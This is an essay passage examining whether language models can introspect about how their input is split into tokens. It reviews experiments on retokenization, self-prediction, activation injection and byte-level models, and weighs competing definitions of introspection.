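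The test is then to send an open model "berry" in each of the six forms and ask how many tokens the word has. A model that relies on stored knowledge will output 1 every time. If it outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, it must be using its input, because the text is identical in all six cases.

### Whether the split survives inside the model

A model can give such a report only if some trace of the split is left when it composes its answer. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, looked for one in OLMo 2 7B. They took programming problems, split the text in unusual ways and recorded the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. For each layer ℓ and each split μ, they computed the difference

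x = h(ℓ, μ) − h(ℓ, 0),

where h(ℓ, 0) is the state that the canonical split produces. If the model treated all splits as the same text, x would be zero.

The differences were large early in training. They later shrank a great deal, though they never disappeared, so the model learned to treat the splits as similar but not identical. In the final layer, however, the average difference grew during training. This growth may be weak evidence about sensitivity to the split, since the final layer in this measurement differs from the previous one only by a rescaling step.

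The trace is strong enough to affect what the model writes. Jain and colleagues gave the model the same problems split into tokens in different ways and had it choose the most probable token at every step, so any change in the output had to come from the split. The model often wrote different programs for different splits of the same problem, and it solved some problems only when the split was unusual.

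This is good evidence that the model's state depends on the split. The model may still be unable to report where the cuts were, because two states can differ without either containing a readable record of them. Researchers could check for such a record by training a probe to recover the cuts from the later layers and testing it on new words. The record may fade by then. Jain and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which the early layers gather the pieces of a word and rebuild its usual form. If the later layers work mainly with the rebuilt word, they may have lost the details of how it was split.

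*Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models understand words split in unusual ways, and that models trained as assistants also continue such text fluently, while untuned models do not. In some areas, such as arithmetic and code, a more intuitive split improved their performance. But a model can understand a word without being able to say how it was split. If it did detect something odd about the word, it might mistake this for a misspelling by the user, much as ChatGPT did with "riedenheit".

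In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) argue that models can even mistake a new way of splitting a word into tokens for a new word. They bracketed 5 per cent of the content words in news articles and told open models to replace only those words. In over 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes returned the same word in different tokens. For example, "unbelievable" went in as one token and came back as "un", "bel" and "ievable". Ayoobi and colleagues call this a phantom edit and say that the model "believes" it has replaced the word, because the token IDs have changed.

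The experiment doesn't establish what the models believed. They often failed to replace a word, and a model can repeat a word using a different sequence of tokens, especially at the fairly random setting used here. The brackets may also have contributed. A word directly after a bracket has no space in front of it, so a model that copies the word without the bracket will probably use a different token. A simple control would be to tell the same models to copy the articles without changing anything. If they produced new splits about as often, we wouldn't need to suppose that they were trying to edit.

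Results for English may not hold for other languages, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* finds that models handle unusual tokenizations better in some languages than in others.

### When a correct report is introspection

Even if a model gave the right number of tokens for each of the six versions of "berry", researchers might disagree about whether this was introspection, because some definitions require more than others.

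Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use the least demanding definition of introspection. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state with the report. They applied this definition to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro's description of how it wrote a poem about elephants. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the model was imitating human writers.

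Comșa and Shanahan's positive example involves temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. API users set the temperature for each conversation, so a model can't have learned the current value in training. When asked directly, Gemini 1.0 Pro usually denied having a temperature, while acknowledging that "traditional language models" have one. The researchers then told it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a setting of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "HIGH". Because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn led to the answer, they accept this as a minimal case of introspection. They didn't measure how often the answers were right.

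Anyone who read the two sentences could have made the same judgement. The example therefore fails the stricter requirement that the report change with the internal state even when the visible text stays the same. Tokens are a harder case than temperature because splitting a prompt differently does not change its text.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to predict the same behaviour from the same information. Each model predicted itself better than another model could, which suggests that it had access to something the other lacked. The advantage was small and held only for short tasks. The second inequality in the token test above, s(m, m) > s(n, m), applies the same idea.

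Singh and colleagues set two conditions. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. They show that an experiment can easily fail this condition. In a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, models read a false statement, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and had to predict how strongly their internal values favoured the true or the false answer by choosing one of three groups. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time about the true answer. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it scored 50 per cent, so the model could have achieved its score without access to its own processing.

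Their second condition is that the report must come from a representation of the model's own state, such as "my answer was a guess". A report can be accurate without meeting this condition. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value is too large. Its reports would be reliable and caused by an internal state, but the rule wouldn't be monitoring anything in their sense.

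"I process tokens" does badly by all of these standards, though it is true.

| Standard | Does "I process tokens" meet it? | What would meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comșa and Shanahan: the state causes an accurate report | Probably not, if the model would say the same however its input arrived | Different correct counts for different splits of one word |
| Binder and colleagues: the model predicts itself better than another model can | No, any model can say this about any other | Marking its own token boundaries better than an equally trained model can |
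| Singh and colleagues: privileged access | No, anyone who has read about language models could say it | A report about processing that the input doesn't give away |
| Singh and colleagues: a representation of its own state | No evidence that it does | Evidence from inside the network, as well as accurate reports |

The third row is a problem for the token test because the split is part of the model's input, and a classifier given the input embeddings could count the tokens perfectly. Under Singh and colleagues' conditions, a model that correctly reported three tokens would be describing its input, which is closer to perception than to introspection. To meet the conditions, it would have to report something about what it did with that input, for example that it guessed a count because it had failed to recover the letters inside a token. People also want this kind of report when they ask a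 model why it miscounted.

### The case for limited introspection

People who credit models with some introspection can reply that Singh and colleagues demand more than the claim requires. Singh and colleagues concede part of this, acknowledging that the researchers they criticize define introspection by what a model can do, and that there is a philosophical tradition in which people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use on others. Comșa and Shanahan place their definition in that tradition. If human self-knowledge is partly inference, it would be odd to disqualify a model for inferring.

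The argument is harder to settle for experiments in which researchers directly change a model's internal values. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lindsey added the pattern for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude sometimes did, and it rarely reported one when nothing had been injected. A reader could not have worked out the answer from the prompt alone.

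Singh and colleagues accept that this experiment meets their first condition, but they suspect the models detect only that something is unusual. They repeated it with open models and added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B detected real injections, as Claude had, but they also reported injections in many of the trials with the odd prompt. When the models could choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither, Llama scored near chance and Qwen mostly answered "neither".

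One experiment partly addresses this criticism. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations while it processed one of them, and asked it which one. The finished base model chose correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. A vague sense that something is wrong wouldn't be enough to identify the sentence. But accuracy was only 37.7 per cent when they altered the activations at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

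Rubin and colleagues draw the modest conclusion that the alteration leaves an obvious trace, which a model can learn to report without being able to inspect the rest of its processing. Early in training, while the model was still guessing, a probe could already identify the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time. Even in an untrained network, the probe scored 37.2 per cent.

A model that learned to count its own tokens would have real but narrow access to its input, which would be no reason to trust its account of how it added 36 and 59. A wrong count would also be hard to interpret. In Rubin and colleagues' experiment, the information was present long before the model could report it, so a model that reports the wrong number of tokens may still represent the right number internally.

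### Asking a model that has no tokens

Some language models take in raw bytes, which in English means roughly one letter at a time. Researchers can use these models to test where the sentence "I process tokens" comes from. If a byte-level model is trained on recent web text, its training data will include many statements that language models process tokens instead of letters. When asked how it reads "strawberry", the model can repeat that description, which would be false in its case, or describe its own input correctly.

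If a byte-level model claimed to see tokens, this would show that a model can say so without seeing them. The same claim from an ordinary model would then be no evidence of introspection. Gemini made a similar mistake in the opposite direction when it said that other models had a temperature but it did not. That makes it easy to imagine a byte-level model falsely claiming to see tokens, but we can't predict how common such claims would be from one model's answers about a different setting.

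A correct answer would need more checking, because the developer may have told the model what it is, in fine-tuning or in the system prompt, or the model may have noticed that it spells well and inferred that it sees letters. The cleanest comparison would use two models trained on the same text, one reading tokens and the other reading bytes. The researcher would fine-tune both on the same conversations, with every mention of tokens and bytes removed, and ask them the same questions before giving them any spelling to do. If both claimed to see tokens equally often, the claim would come from the training text. If the byte-level model made the claim less often, some information about the form of its input would be affecting its answers.

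The wording of the question matters because a byte, like a token, is a numbered unit from a fixed vocabulary, and one could fairly call it a very small token. A better question is whether the model receives "strawberry" as one unit, a few or ten. For a byte-level model, the correct answer is ten, or eleven with the space.

The researcher could also wait for the byte-level model to miscount letters. Fu and colleagues found that models mainly miscount repeated letters, and a model that reads single letters may sometimes do so too. If it then said it had miscounted because it sees tokens, its explanation would be wrong.
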